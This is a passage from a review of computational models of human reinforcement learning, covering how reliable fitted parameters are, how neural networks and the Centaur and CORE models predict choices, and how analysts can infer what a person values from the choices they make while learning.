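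Schurr and colleagues call the remainder noise, but it can include real changes that their questionnaire missed, such as a loss of concentration during the task. When they simulated people whose parameters never changed, the ICCs were almost perfect, so a shortage of trials can't explain the variation they found. This depends on the fit's strong assumption that each person's weekly values cluster around that person's own average. When they fitted the data without it, every ICC fell, and most were below 0.5.

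Two of the tasks measured preferences that people do not have to learn by trial and error. Attitude to risk had an ICC of 0.95, and the rate at which people discounted delayed money had an ICC of 0.93. But both drifted with practice, as people took more risks and became more patient. An analyst who compared one person's first week with another's twelfth could mistake this drift for a difference in what the two people want.

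### The same people in different tasks

A parameter that is stable in one task may still not describe how a person learns in general. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was correct 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes held a coin on 75% of trials and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. The third was the picture task used to study working memory, with three keys and feedback that was always correct.

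The same people had very different fitted parameters in the three tasks. The average learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the picture task. Parameters differed more between tasks than between people within any one task.

A person could still be a relatively fast learner in all three tasks. To check, Eckstein and colleagues predicted each parameter in one task from the same parameter in another, controlling for age. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship.

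| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choice | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning from positive outcomes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning from negative outcomes | not estimated | not estimated | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | not estimated | 0.10 | not estimated |

Only the first two parameters were significantly related across tasks, and only between the butterfly task and each of the other two, boxes and pictures. When Eckstein and colleagues simulated people with the same parameters in all three tasks, the fits showed the relationship for every parameter, so the method can detect such a relationship.

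The learning rate for negative outcomes even changed differently with age in the two tasks. In the box task, it fell during childhood to a minimum at about 13 to 15 and then rose again, whereas in the picture task it increased into early adulthood. A study of teenagers that used only one of these tasks would reach a conclusion that conflicts with results from the other.

The likely reason is that the tasks call for different behaviour. An error in the picture task proves that the key was wrong, so people should act on it at once. In the other task, the better box is empty a quarter of the time, so people do better if they ignore a single failure. In both tasks, people who performed well tended to have a learning rate that suited the task. The fitted value may therefore partly reflect how well people adapt to a task rather than a fixed speed of learning. Another difference is that only the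 model for the picture task included working memory, which lowers the fitted learning rate.

Randomness of choice carried over best, perhaps because it reflected how much attention people paid to the experiment. People who chose more randomly also tended to miss more trials and respond more slowly, and a general factor of this kind explained 25% of the variation in the whole dataset.

The information bonuses that Witte, Thalmann and Schulz estimated for exploration also carried over only weakly from the horizon task to other bandit tasks. Correlations between tasks are also harder to interpret when people have practised the tasks. Schurr and colleagues warn that practice can make otherwise independent parameters correlate, because it changes all of them over the same weeks.

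### How much better fits and better tasks can help

Some researchers reply that poor reliability comes from the methods and that better methods will fix it. Hierarchical fitting does help. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, it raised the ICC of β from 0.08 to 0.42, though the ICCs of the learning rates reached only 0.22. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' joint model, the correlations between sessions were 0.71 and 0.85 for the two learning rates and 0.68 and 0.64 for the two sensitivities.

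These last figures describe how stable the underlying parameters are, not how accurately one session measures them. A doctor who tests a patient once still gets an estimate with a reliability of about 0.6. Correlating individual estimates from a joint model doesn't solve this, because the model has already used each session to adjust the other's estimates. Joint fitting also helps little or not at all in some datasets. In a more complex model of Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, it raised the ICC for learning from losses only from 0.28 to 0.37, and in the bandit task it didn't improve reliability.

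Collecting more data is another remedy. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows, with data from more than 250 people, that reliability improves with the number of trials. It also reports that some measures may need more than one session to become stable. To see why, suppose that lasting differences between people contribute 4 units of variance, day-to-day changes contribute 3, and estimation noise contributes 3.

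| Data from each person | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One session | 0.40 |
| One session with twice as many choices | 0.47 |
| One session with unlimited choices | 0.57 |
| Average of two ordinary sessions | 0.57 |
| Average of four ordinary sessions | 0.73 |

Adding sessions averages out day-to-day changes as well as noise, while adding choices within a session reduces only the noise. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants a reliability of 0.8 from the smartphone game would need to average about 4 runs for learning from losses and about 14 runs (2,100 choices) for learning from wins.

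Changing the task can be more efficient, as in the robot experiments. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, the measures had fair to excellent reliability in 57 people retested after a week. Schaaf and colleagues cite work by Loosen and colleagues in which people stated their predictions, so the researchers could calculate the learning rate from how far each prediction moved. The learning rate's reliability was 0.74 to 0.82. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable differences between people from fewer than 100 trials per task, but in tasks like the Stroop, which don't require people to learn how rewarding each option is.

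Learning tasks are hard to repeat because people can be new to a task only once. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest giving everyone a familiarisation session before the first measurement, since the parameters are more stable afterwards. This suits a trial that tests the same patients repeatedly, but if a researcher wants to know how people learn something unfamiliar, the behaviour of interest would occur during the familiarisation session.

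## Do neural networks predict choices better than classical learning models, and what do they explain?

Every learner model described so far starts from an equation a researcher wrote. If the equation leaves out something people do, the omission distorts the parameter estimates. For example, fitting a model without a choice kernel can make a tendency to repeat choices look like a learning bias. Comparing several equations helps only if one of them includes the missing process. A neural network can show whether anything is missing, because it starts with very few assumptions about how past choices and rewards affect the next choice.

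### How a network learns to predict choices

A recurrent neural network carries a few numbers, its hidden units, from one trial to the next. After each trial it takes in the choice and the reward, updates the hidden units, and turns them into a probability for each option. A delta-rule model does the same with its Q values. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, tried several designs. One of the simplest updates its units by

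h ← Wh + b

where h is the list of hidden units, and W and b are weights that depend on what has just happened, such as choosing A and winning. The delta rule with α = 0.3 is a special case. It multiplies the value of the chosen option by 0.7, then adds 0.3 after a reward and nothing after a failure. In the network, training finds these numbers, and they can be different for every combination of choice and outcome. The main networks in the paper use gated recurrent units, in which the size of an update can also depend on the current state of the hidden units.

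Researchers start with random weights, give the network the real choices and rewards trial by trial, and adjust the weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next choice. This is maximum likelihood again, but a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while the classical models have 2 to 10 parameters. To keep the network from memorising the training trials, researchers stop training when its predictions on a second set of trials stop improving, then score it on a third set.

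Comparing a classical model's score with a network's gives a rough estimate of how much the classical model misses. Suppose guessing between two options scores −0.69 per choice, a delta rule scores −0.50 and a network scores −0.48. The delta rule improves on guessing by 0.19 and the network by 0.21, so the delta rule achieves about 90% of the network's improvement. The true shortfall could be larger, because a better network might predict the choices more accurately. If the network does no better than the delta rule, the delta rule may be adequate, or there may be too few choices to train the network.

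### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An and colleagues fitted their networks to eight datasets from six reward tasks, three with monkeys, rats or mice and three with people. In every dataset, the best network predicted choices better than all the classical models, which numbered more than 30 for the animal tasks, though they acknowledge that some of the improvements were small. Networks with one or two units were enough for most animals in a reversal task and a two-step task. Liu and colleagues used networks to infer weight updates in a wheel task that mice learn from scratch. These networks predicted the choices of held-out mice slightly better than REINFORCE did.

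The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they beat the classical models, and most experiments with people record only a few hundred. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then a tiny "student" network for each individual to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A probability of 0.8 for A is more informative than the fact that the person chose A. For one mouse, this method needed 350 trials to beat the best classical model, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000.

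The human datasets covered 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people, with 150 to 200 trials each. Student networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. In the main analysis, however, the test trials were interspersed with the training trials, which can leak information between neighbouring choices. The strategy a student network learns for one person also partly reflects the other people in the teacher network's data, just as one person's estimate partly reflects the rest of the group in hierarchical fitting.

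The small networks also revealed specific errors in the classical models. A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices in the reversal task suggested that after a failure, the value of the chosen option moves towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as in the delta rule. Suppose the monkey values A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.2. One failure on A lowers its value to 0.64 under the delta rule and to 0.70 under the new rule. After five failures in a row on A, a monkey following the delta rule prefers B. Under the new rule, the value of A approaches 0.3 but never falls below it, so the monkey becomes indifferent and doesn't prefer B until choosing B is rewarded. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

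Another pattern appeared in the two-step task. The networks fitted to several rats and mice moved towards indifference between the options after a reward that followed a rare transition. Neither a habitual learner nor a planner would do this. Animals that showed the pattern more strongly performed better (correlation 0.62), which suggests that it reflects something real in the animals.

### Replacing parts of a classical model

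A small network is still hard to interpret if each of its units mixes several influences, and ordinary training does not prevent this. In 2023, Miller and colleagues introduced disentangled recurrent networks, which add random noise to every stored variable. Training can reduce the noise in a variable, but doing so incurs a penalty, so variables that contribute little to the predictions end up as mostly noise. When the researchers simulated choices from known models, the remaining variables recovered the form of those models. The method also produced simple models of rats choosing between two options. The number of variables that remain depends on the size of the penalty, so it is not a direct count of the processes in a rat's brain.

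Eckstein and colleagues build hybrids by replacing one part of a classical model at a time with a neural network. For example, a hybrid might keep the softmax and one value per option but let a network compute the update. If the predictions improve a lot, the old update formula was wrong, and if they barely improve, the model is missing something else. In data from people choosing among four options with drifting payoffs, the hybrids needed a memory of earlier trials to predict about as well as an unrestricted network. This agrees with the evidence from the picture task that a single running average describes human learning poorly.

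Ger and colleagues (2024) kept the classical parameters, α and β, but let them change during a session. They trained a network on simulated learners with known parameters to estimate α and β on every trial from the choices and rewards. The network then predicted people's choices in a two-armed bandit task better than a standard fit with constant parameters. The better predictions do not prove that α and β changed. The network estimates only those parameters, so its estimate of β might fall when someone lost interest in the money or began to explore.

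In a different approach, Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that predict choices. A fitting routine set each program's parameters and scored it, and the language model received the best programs as examples for the next round. For people, rats and fruit flies, this process found programs that predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) mentions a related method, GeCCo, whose programs matched or exceeded the best handcrafted models.

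Programs are easier to read than network weights, but a readable program can still be misleading. A language model trained on a lot of psychology is likely to name a variable "value" whether or not the variable represents what someone wants. Different programs can also make nearly the same predictions, as the interchangeable update rules in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* do.

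### Centaur

The models above are each fitted to one task at a time, whereas Centaur is meant to predict choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1 70B. To fine-tune it, the researchers continued its training on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each session is a text that gives the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. The researchers left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict only the key presses.

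Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants kept out of its training data and on experiments that were not in that data. The table converts the published scores into the probability that each model typically gave to a person's actual response.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a magic-carpet story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
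| Bandit task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law-school admission test | 19% | 15% | none available |

Psych-101 includes the two-step task with a spaceship story but not with a magic carpet story. It includes bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. It contains no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted people's responses well in six other types of experiment outside its training data.

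The comparison models were weaker than this table suggests. Binz and colleagues used 14 cognitive and statistical models, including several based on reinforcement learning, but fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants in an experiment. Each model therefore had to use the same α and β for every new person. Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices, so it can adapt to someone who often repeats the same choice or chooses at random.

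Centaur's average advantage over the cognitive models, 0.13 per choice, is larger than it may look. Suppose half the people in an experiment choose the better option 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time. A model that uses the right percentage for each person scores −0.50 per choice, and a model that uses 75% for everyone scores −0.56. That difference of 0.06 is only about half of Centaur's advantage. But Llama's scores suggest that the comparison was easy, since Llama nearly matched the cognitive models on familiar experiments without any fine-tuning on human choices.

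For the new experiments, the cognitive models used parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. The cognitive model's 38% is close to the 33% probability that guessing gives each choice when there are three options, which mainly shows that its parameters did not carry over. It is little evidence of how well the same model would do if fitted to the new data.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

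Centaur might predict choices well without using information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested the model without the task description and without the record of past choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models without the task description, but when it lacked the past choices, it did worse than them on some tasks. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from regularities in sequences of choices.

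In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the keys people had pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the key presses, and on all four when the instructions were missing or misleading. But its predictions were always better with the original text, so it uses some of the task information. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not really understand the instructions.

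The test with only key presses is good evidence that choice histories contain a lot of information that the cognitive models miss. The "J" test is harder to interpret because the rest of the text still showed people pressing other keys, and Centaur was trained to predict what people did. The best prediction was that they would continue as before, regardless of the new instruction. A cleaner test would start a simulated session with the new instruction and no human choices.

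Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments, using eight language models they had fine-tuned, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained after they removed part of the text. Without the instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced what people saw and the outcomes of their choices with vague phrases such as "some points", the figure fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With choice history alone it was −26%, and they conclude that this history is not enough to predict people's choices.

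Their result shows that these models normally use the stimuli and outcomes. It does not show how much information a choice history contains, because a model does worse than guessing only when it is confident and wrong. The models had never seen text with the details removed, which probably explains some of the drop. Fine-tuning a fresh model on choice histories alone would be a better measure of the information in them. The drop was much smaller when only the instructions were missing, so both sets of tests suggest that these models depend mainly on what happened during the session and much less on what people were told beforehand.

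Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants if they trained enough additional weights. Larger models had a clear advantage only on new experiments. On 18 of these, just three of their 14 models fine-tuned on Psych-101 beat the best model without fine-tuning.

### Running Centaur on its own

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur produce whole sessions on its own, which is a harder test. In the horizon task, it earned about as many points per choice as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. In the two-step task, its simulated sessions showed habitual learning, planning or a mixture of the two, as the human sessions did.

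*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. In simulations of the horizon task, Centaur did not adjust its behaviour to the number of choices left the way people do. In some runs of a bandit task where the better option swapped after 50 trials, Centaur never switched to the new one. Llama predicted the recorded choices less well than Centaur, but adapted to the swap more convincingly when it generated its own choices. This test compared Centaur with a simulated delta-rule learner rather than with people, but a participant who kept choosing the worse option for 50 trials would be unusual. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

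In the horizon task, Binz and colleagues measured total points and a fitted information bonus, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often choices were optimal at each stage of a game. A model can match people on the first two measures and still fail to show the effect the task was designed to produce.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) value the Psych-101 collection but argue that nobody has severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter to psychological theory, and that it has none of the basic limits of human cognition. They add that successful prediction would not amount to an explanation even if Centaur behaved like a person.

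Later papers from Centaur's developers address parts of this criticism. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, introduced Psych-201, a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Fine-tuning still improved predictions on Psych-201 tasks that were not part of Centaur's training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that Centaur generalises but doesn't answer the objection about explanation.

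### A successor with explicit mechanisms

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, take up the question of mechanism with a new model, CORE. It converts each session's text into speech sounds and stores associations between them in several layers of memory. For a single association H, its update reduces to

H ← fH + α(x − fH)

where x is the current input, f is the fraction of the old memory that survives, and α is the learning rate. With f = 1, this is the delta rule with x in place of the reward. In CORE, both f and α change with the context.

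Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. It predicted held-out sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though Centaur was fine-tuned on the smaller Psych-101 collection. In a fairer comparison, CORE beat a matched transformer, the type of network that language models use, in all 62 studies. Removing CORE's layers made its held-out score 38% worse. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors made it only 2% worse, so CORE's success is weak evidence that people learn from prediction errors.

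When Binz and Schulz ran CORE on its own, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of 11 on reinforcement learning. This is a much broader test than Centaur received in either paper, although CORE had trained on these experiments. It failed to reproduce, for example, the finding that people plan more when they hear an intuitive story about the two-step task. This is another sign that such models respond too little to what people believe about the task.

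### Good predictions without a variable for value

A network can predict someone's choices without representing what the person wants. It receives both rewards and choices as inputs. If an analyst recorded a coin as 0 and no coin as 1, a newly trained network could make exactly the same predictions with different weights. A delta-rule model with a positive β would fit badly after the same change, because its equations are based on the assumption that people choose what has brought larger numbers. That assumption, which the network lacks, allows researchers to interpret ρ as how much someone values a coin. CORE's prediction errors are about the text of the session, and a reward is only one part of that text.

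The same predictions are therefore compatible with different values. Suppose a network correctly predicts that a person will choose A over B 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If β is 5, A may be worth 0.2 coins more to the person than B. A may also be worth only 0.1 coins more, with habit adding the other half of the log-odds. Or the two may be worth the same, and the person may choose A more often out of curiosity. A better network would estimate the 73% more precisely, but it would not help us choose between these explanations.

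The explanations make different predictions about new situations, such as a devaluation test in which the coins become worthless. In a learner model, the analyst can set ρ to 0 and see which choices the model predicts. A network trained only on choices made for valuable coins has no equivalent setting. With Centaur, the analyst could add a sentence saying that the coins are worthless, but the tests with altered instructions give little reason to expect Centaur to respond correctly.

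Information about the person does not solve this problem either. Binz and colleagues (2026) gave language models details such as each participant's age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire results, and the effect on predictions of individual choices was close to zero. The model in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. If that works, it would show that something about the person carries over between tasks, but that something could as easily be a habit or a way of exploring as a preference.

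### Using a network to improve a learner model

Networks are more useful for value inference when researchers use them to find what a learner model leaves out. In one method, scientific regret minimisation, researchers look for individual choices that a flexible model predicts well and an interpretable model predicts badly. Binz and colleagues tried it on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability.

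The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. A model of this strategy fitted better than the three models in the original study, but much worse than Centaur (an AIC of 181.7 against 72.5). In the choices that only Centaur predicted well, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The final model is as simple to read as the first, and it corrects the first model's mistaken implication that an expert's reliability mattered only in a tie.

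That task involved no learning, but the same procedure can work on records of learning. For instance, the network revealed the monkey's drift towards the other option, and a revised learner model then reproduced it. An analyst who wants to infer values could compare the learner model with a network before interpreting ρ or β. If the network predicts much better, the learner model is missing something that may have distorted both parameters. If the two predict equally well on a long record, the analyst still has to separate value from habit, for example with a devaluation test.

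## How reliable are learner models when the aim is to infer what a person values?

Suppose a person who wants coins is choosing between two options. Option A pays a coin on 50% of plays and option B on 70%, but the person doesn't know this. They try A twice and win both times, which has a one in four chance of happening. With α = 0.1, β = 5 and starting values of 0, they now choose A 72% of the time. An analyst who knows β and assumes the person already knows how often each option pays will conclude that A is worth 0.19 coins more to them than B, even though B pays 0.2 coins more on average.

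An analyst with a learner model instead works out how much a coin must be worth to this person for two wins on A to produce a 72% preference for A. With the right α and β, the answer is 1. Multiplying this by the payoff rates gives 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so the analyst correctly ranks B above A, although the person chooses A more often. If the analyst wrongly uses α = 0.3, the inferred worth of a coin falls to 0.37, but B still ranks higher, at 0.26 against 0.19.

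This calculation uses the outcomes as well as the choices. In everyday life, an assistant often has a record of the choices, such as which films someone watched, but not of how much they enjoyed each one.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this harder problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round, a person suggests an option, and a helper program picks that option or a different one. Only the person sees the reward. All the people were simulated. They played 50 rounds with four options, and each option's chance of giving a reward was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

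Before testing assistance, the researchers tested inference alone. A program estimated the four payoff probabilities from five choices. The table converts the published scores into the typical factor by which the choices changed the plausibility of the true probabilities. A factor below 1 means that ignoring the choices would have been better.

| Simulated learner | Program uses the correct learner model | Program assumes the person already knows the payoffs |
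|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Adds a bonus for uncertainty, with noise | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Near-optimal balance of exploring and earning | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The correct model did better than assuming settled preferences for every learner, and that assumption was worse than useless for three of the five. But for the two learners that explore most like people, even the correct model gained only 2 or 3% from five choices, which was enough to avoid a wrong conclusion but too little to reach a useful one.

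The same mistake made the helper harmful. With the correct model, the helper added 2.1 rewards over 50 rounds for the learner that usually picks the best option so far. When it assumed that this learner already knew the payoffs, it lowered the learner's total by 4.0. This can happen when the better option fails on its first few plays and the learner suggests another. A helper that always picks the most frequently suggested option will then stick with that other one, so the learner never sees evidence that the first is better.

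A wrong learner model can be harmful too. A helper designed for Thompson sampling reduced the same learner's total by 2.2 rewards. For a win-stay-lose-shift learner, a helper designed for the near-optimal strategy did slightly more harm than one that assumed no learning. This is a serious problem for real assistance, because several learning rules often fit human choices about equally well.

Win-stay-lose-shift was the easiest strategy to help, although it performs poorly alone. The helper can tell whether the last play was rewarded by whether the person stays or switches. With help, people using this strategy did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy. A later paper, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), extends the framework to people who avoid risk by letting the helper observe how variable each option's rewards are.

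In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer could learn from a much longer record of choices. They prove results for two kinds of learner and use no data from people. One is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can identify this learner's best option by guessing that it is whatever the learner chose last. But no method can reliably recover how much each option is worth to the learner. Someone who ends up always choosing B might value it slightly more than A or ten times as much.

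The other kind of learner ends up choosing by a softmax over the true values, so it keeps making mistakes. An observer can infer how far apart the values are from how often it makes them. If the person settles at choosing B 73% of the time and β is 5, B must be worth 0.2 more than A. But the proof requires the observer to know β, and a real person's choices determine only the product of β and reward sensitivity.

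*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* handles changing behaviour differently, by grouping consecutive attempts at a task and treating each group as if it came from one fixed policy. Larger groups reduce the noise but blur the changes that carry information about the reward. The paper tests the method on simulated agents.

### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

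Mistakes can also be informative when no learning is involved. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. In small artificial problems, nearly every type of bias had some strength at which a correct model of the bias recovered the reward better than it could be recovered from a perfectly rational person.

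One example is a driver who has to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way however much they valued speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook the car in front if they valued speed enough and merged otherwise. Their behaviour provided about half the information needed to tell which of four reward functions they had.

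When the analyst wrongly treated simulated people with biases as rational apart from random noise, the inferred reward was often worse than a guess made without seeing any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was usually much better, which fits the example with α = 0.3 instead of 0.1. But none of these simulated people was learning, and the helpers that failed with the wrong learning rule show that a roughly correct type of model isn't always enough.

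Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer preferences, false beliefs and time inconsistency together in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose a vegetarian meal at a café is worth 10 to someone, a doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1. When the café is six steps away and the doughnut shop is four, the meal is worth 1.4 and the doughnut 1.2, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café still two steps away, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 3.3. The person buys the doughnut, and an analyst who only counts purchases will wrongly infer that the person values doughnuts more.

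Real people judged the behaviour of a simulated person. In one experiment, the simulated person bought doughnuts on two trips and ate at the café on one. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. The paper's interval for the participants runs from 47 to 61%, so they may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 31 people explained one trip and 40 others explained a different one. In both groups, the three most common explanations matched the model's top three. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that the model recovers a real person's preferences, because the participants only judged a simulated person's behaviour.

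In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study more generally how an error in the model of a person affects the inferred reward. They report a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, in the worst case, a model can be almost exactly right about every choice probability and still lead to a very wrong reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

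The optimistic result assumes that choice probabilities respond smoothly and steadily to the reward. Then, on average,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, and c measures how much the choices reveal about the reward. If D is 0.01 and c is 1, the typical error in the reward is at most 0.14. If c is 0.05, it can be 0.63.

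Learner models fit this assumption poorly at the start of a record. If all values start at 0, the first choice is random however much the person wants the reward, so c is 0 for that choice and the bound doesn't limit the error. The bound is also only an upper limit, so an improvement to the model that lowers the largest possible error could still make the inferred reward less accurate.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea in a game about landing a spacecraft, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. With simulated players who had stopped training early, the inferred position gradually became less accurate as the players' behaviour moved further from an expert's. They also recorded ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers fitted a policy that imitated these people and mixed it with expert play in different proportions.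 The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model contained more of the human policy.

This is encouraging, but the models in that series became more accurate in every respect at once. Psychologists usually improve a learner model by adding one process, such as perseveration, while others are still missing.

### Can behaviour alone separate values from planning?

Even a perfect record of what someone would do in every situation might not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this in five steps in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

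1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the person's wants into actions. The planner includes all their biases.
2. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. For example, a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions fits every reward equally well.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd ones are very simple. Perhaps the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or wants only to do exactly what they do. Each takes barely more words than a description of the behaviour itself.
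4. Reversing both parts of an explanation gives another that fits equally well and is about as simple. A person who pursues their goals fairly well behaves exactly like one with the opposite goals who pursues them fairly badly.
5. A sensible account of someone's values and biases is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and which actions count as mistakes.

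Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions about what counts as wanting something or as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They distinguish this from a familiar problem, which is that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number leaves their choices unchanged. That ambiguity doesn't affect the order of the person's preferences.

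The delta rule with softmax illustrates the fourth step. If ρ changes from 1 to −1, every stored value changes sign. If β also changes from 5 to −5, the signs cancel and every choice probability stays the same. The same choices therefore also fit a person who dislikes coins and reliably picks what they like least. Researchers exclude this explanation by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

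The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it only informally. They point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that philosophers have searched for a simple theory for thousands of years. But if the brain produces choices by computing values, a sensible account could be complicated and still be the shortest description of the behaviour. Reasoning like theirs would also seem to show that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, since a "law" that lists every event would fit too. Even if these objections succeed, the fourth step stands, because the reversed explanation is about as short as the sensible one.

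A more practical reply is that a few uncontroversial assumptions may be enough. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong says the result falls well short of general scepticism. On the optimistic view, a program given a few labelled examples of biases and preferences could work out the rest, with help from everything people have written about psychology. The pessimistic view is that biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and this anchoring bias is formally very similar to a taste.

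Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well two such assumptions work in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated people with unknown biases. In one version, they gave the program the rewards for some tasks, which it used to learn the planner. In the other, they assumed that the simulated people plan nearly optimally. Learning the bias improved the inferred rewards somewhat, but the network's inaccuracy worsened them by far more. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions gave better results.

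Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. This is doubtful for human learning, since Eckstein and colleagues found very different learning rates in the same people across three tasks. A learning rule calibrated on one task may therefore lead to wrong inferences about what a person values on the next.

Ordinary learner models are still usable despite this argument, but their conclusions depend on assumptions that the fit can't test. One is that people repeat a choice out of habit rather than because they like it, which is more disputable than the assumption that β is positive.

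### Errors in the order and errors in the scale

Some modelling errors matter more than others to someone who wants to know what a person would prefer. In a simple case, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

k × (v(A) − v(B)) + h

where v is what each option is worth to the person, k is positive and measures how strongly that difference affects choice, and h includes everything else that favours A. An error in k changes the size of the inferred difference but not its direction. Leaving out h can reverse it. Suppose B is worth 0.1 more, k is 5, and habit adds 0.8 in favour of A. The person chooses A 57% of the time, and an analyst who ignores the habit will infer that A is worth 0.06 more.

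| What the model leaves out or gets wrong | Effect on one person's inferred values |
|---|---|
| Splitting βρ into its two parts | Changes the scale only |
| Random exploration | Changes the scale, if it affects all options equally |
| Working memory | Changes the scale, and can change the order if the person learned the options under different memory loads |
| Perseveration | Can change the order, in favour of often-chosen options |
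| A bonus for information | Can change the order, in favour of less familiar options |
| False beliefs about the task | Can change the order, because the wrong option gets the credit |
| Judging outcomes against the alternatives | Can change the order of options from different contexts |

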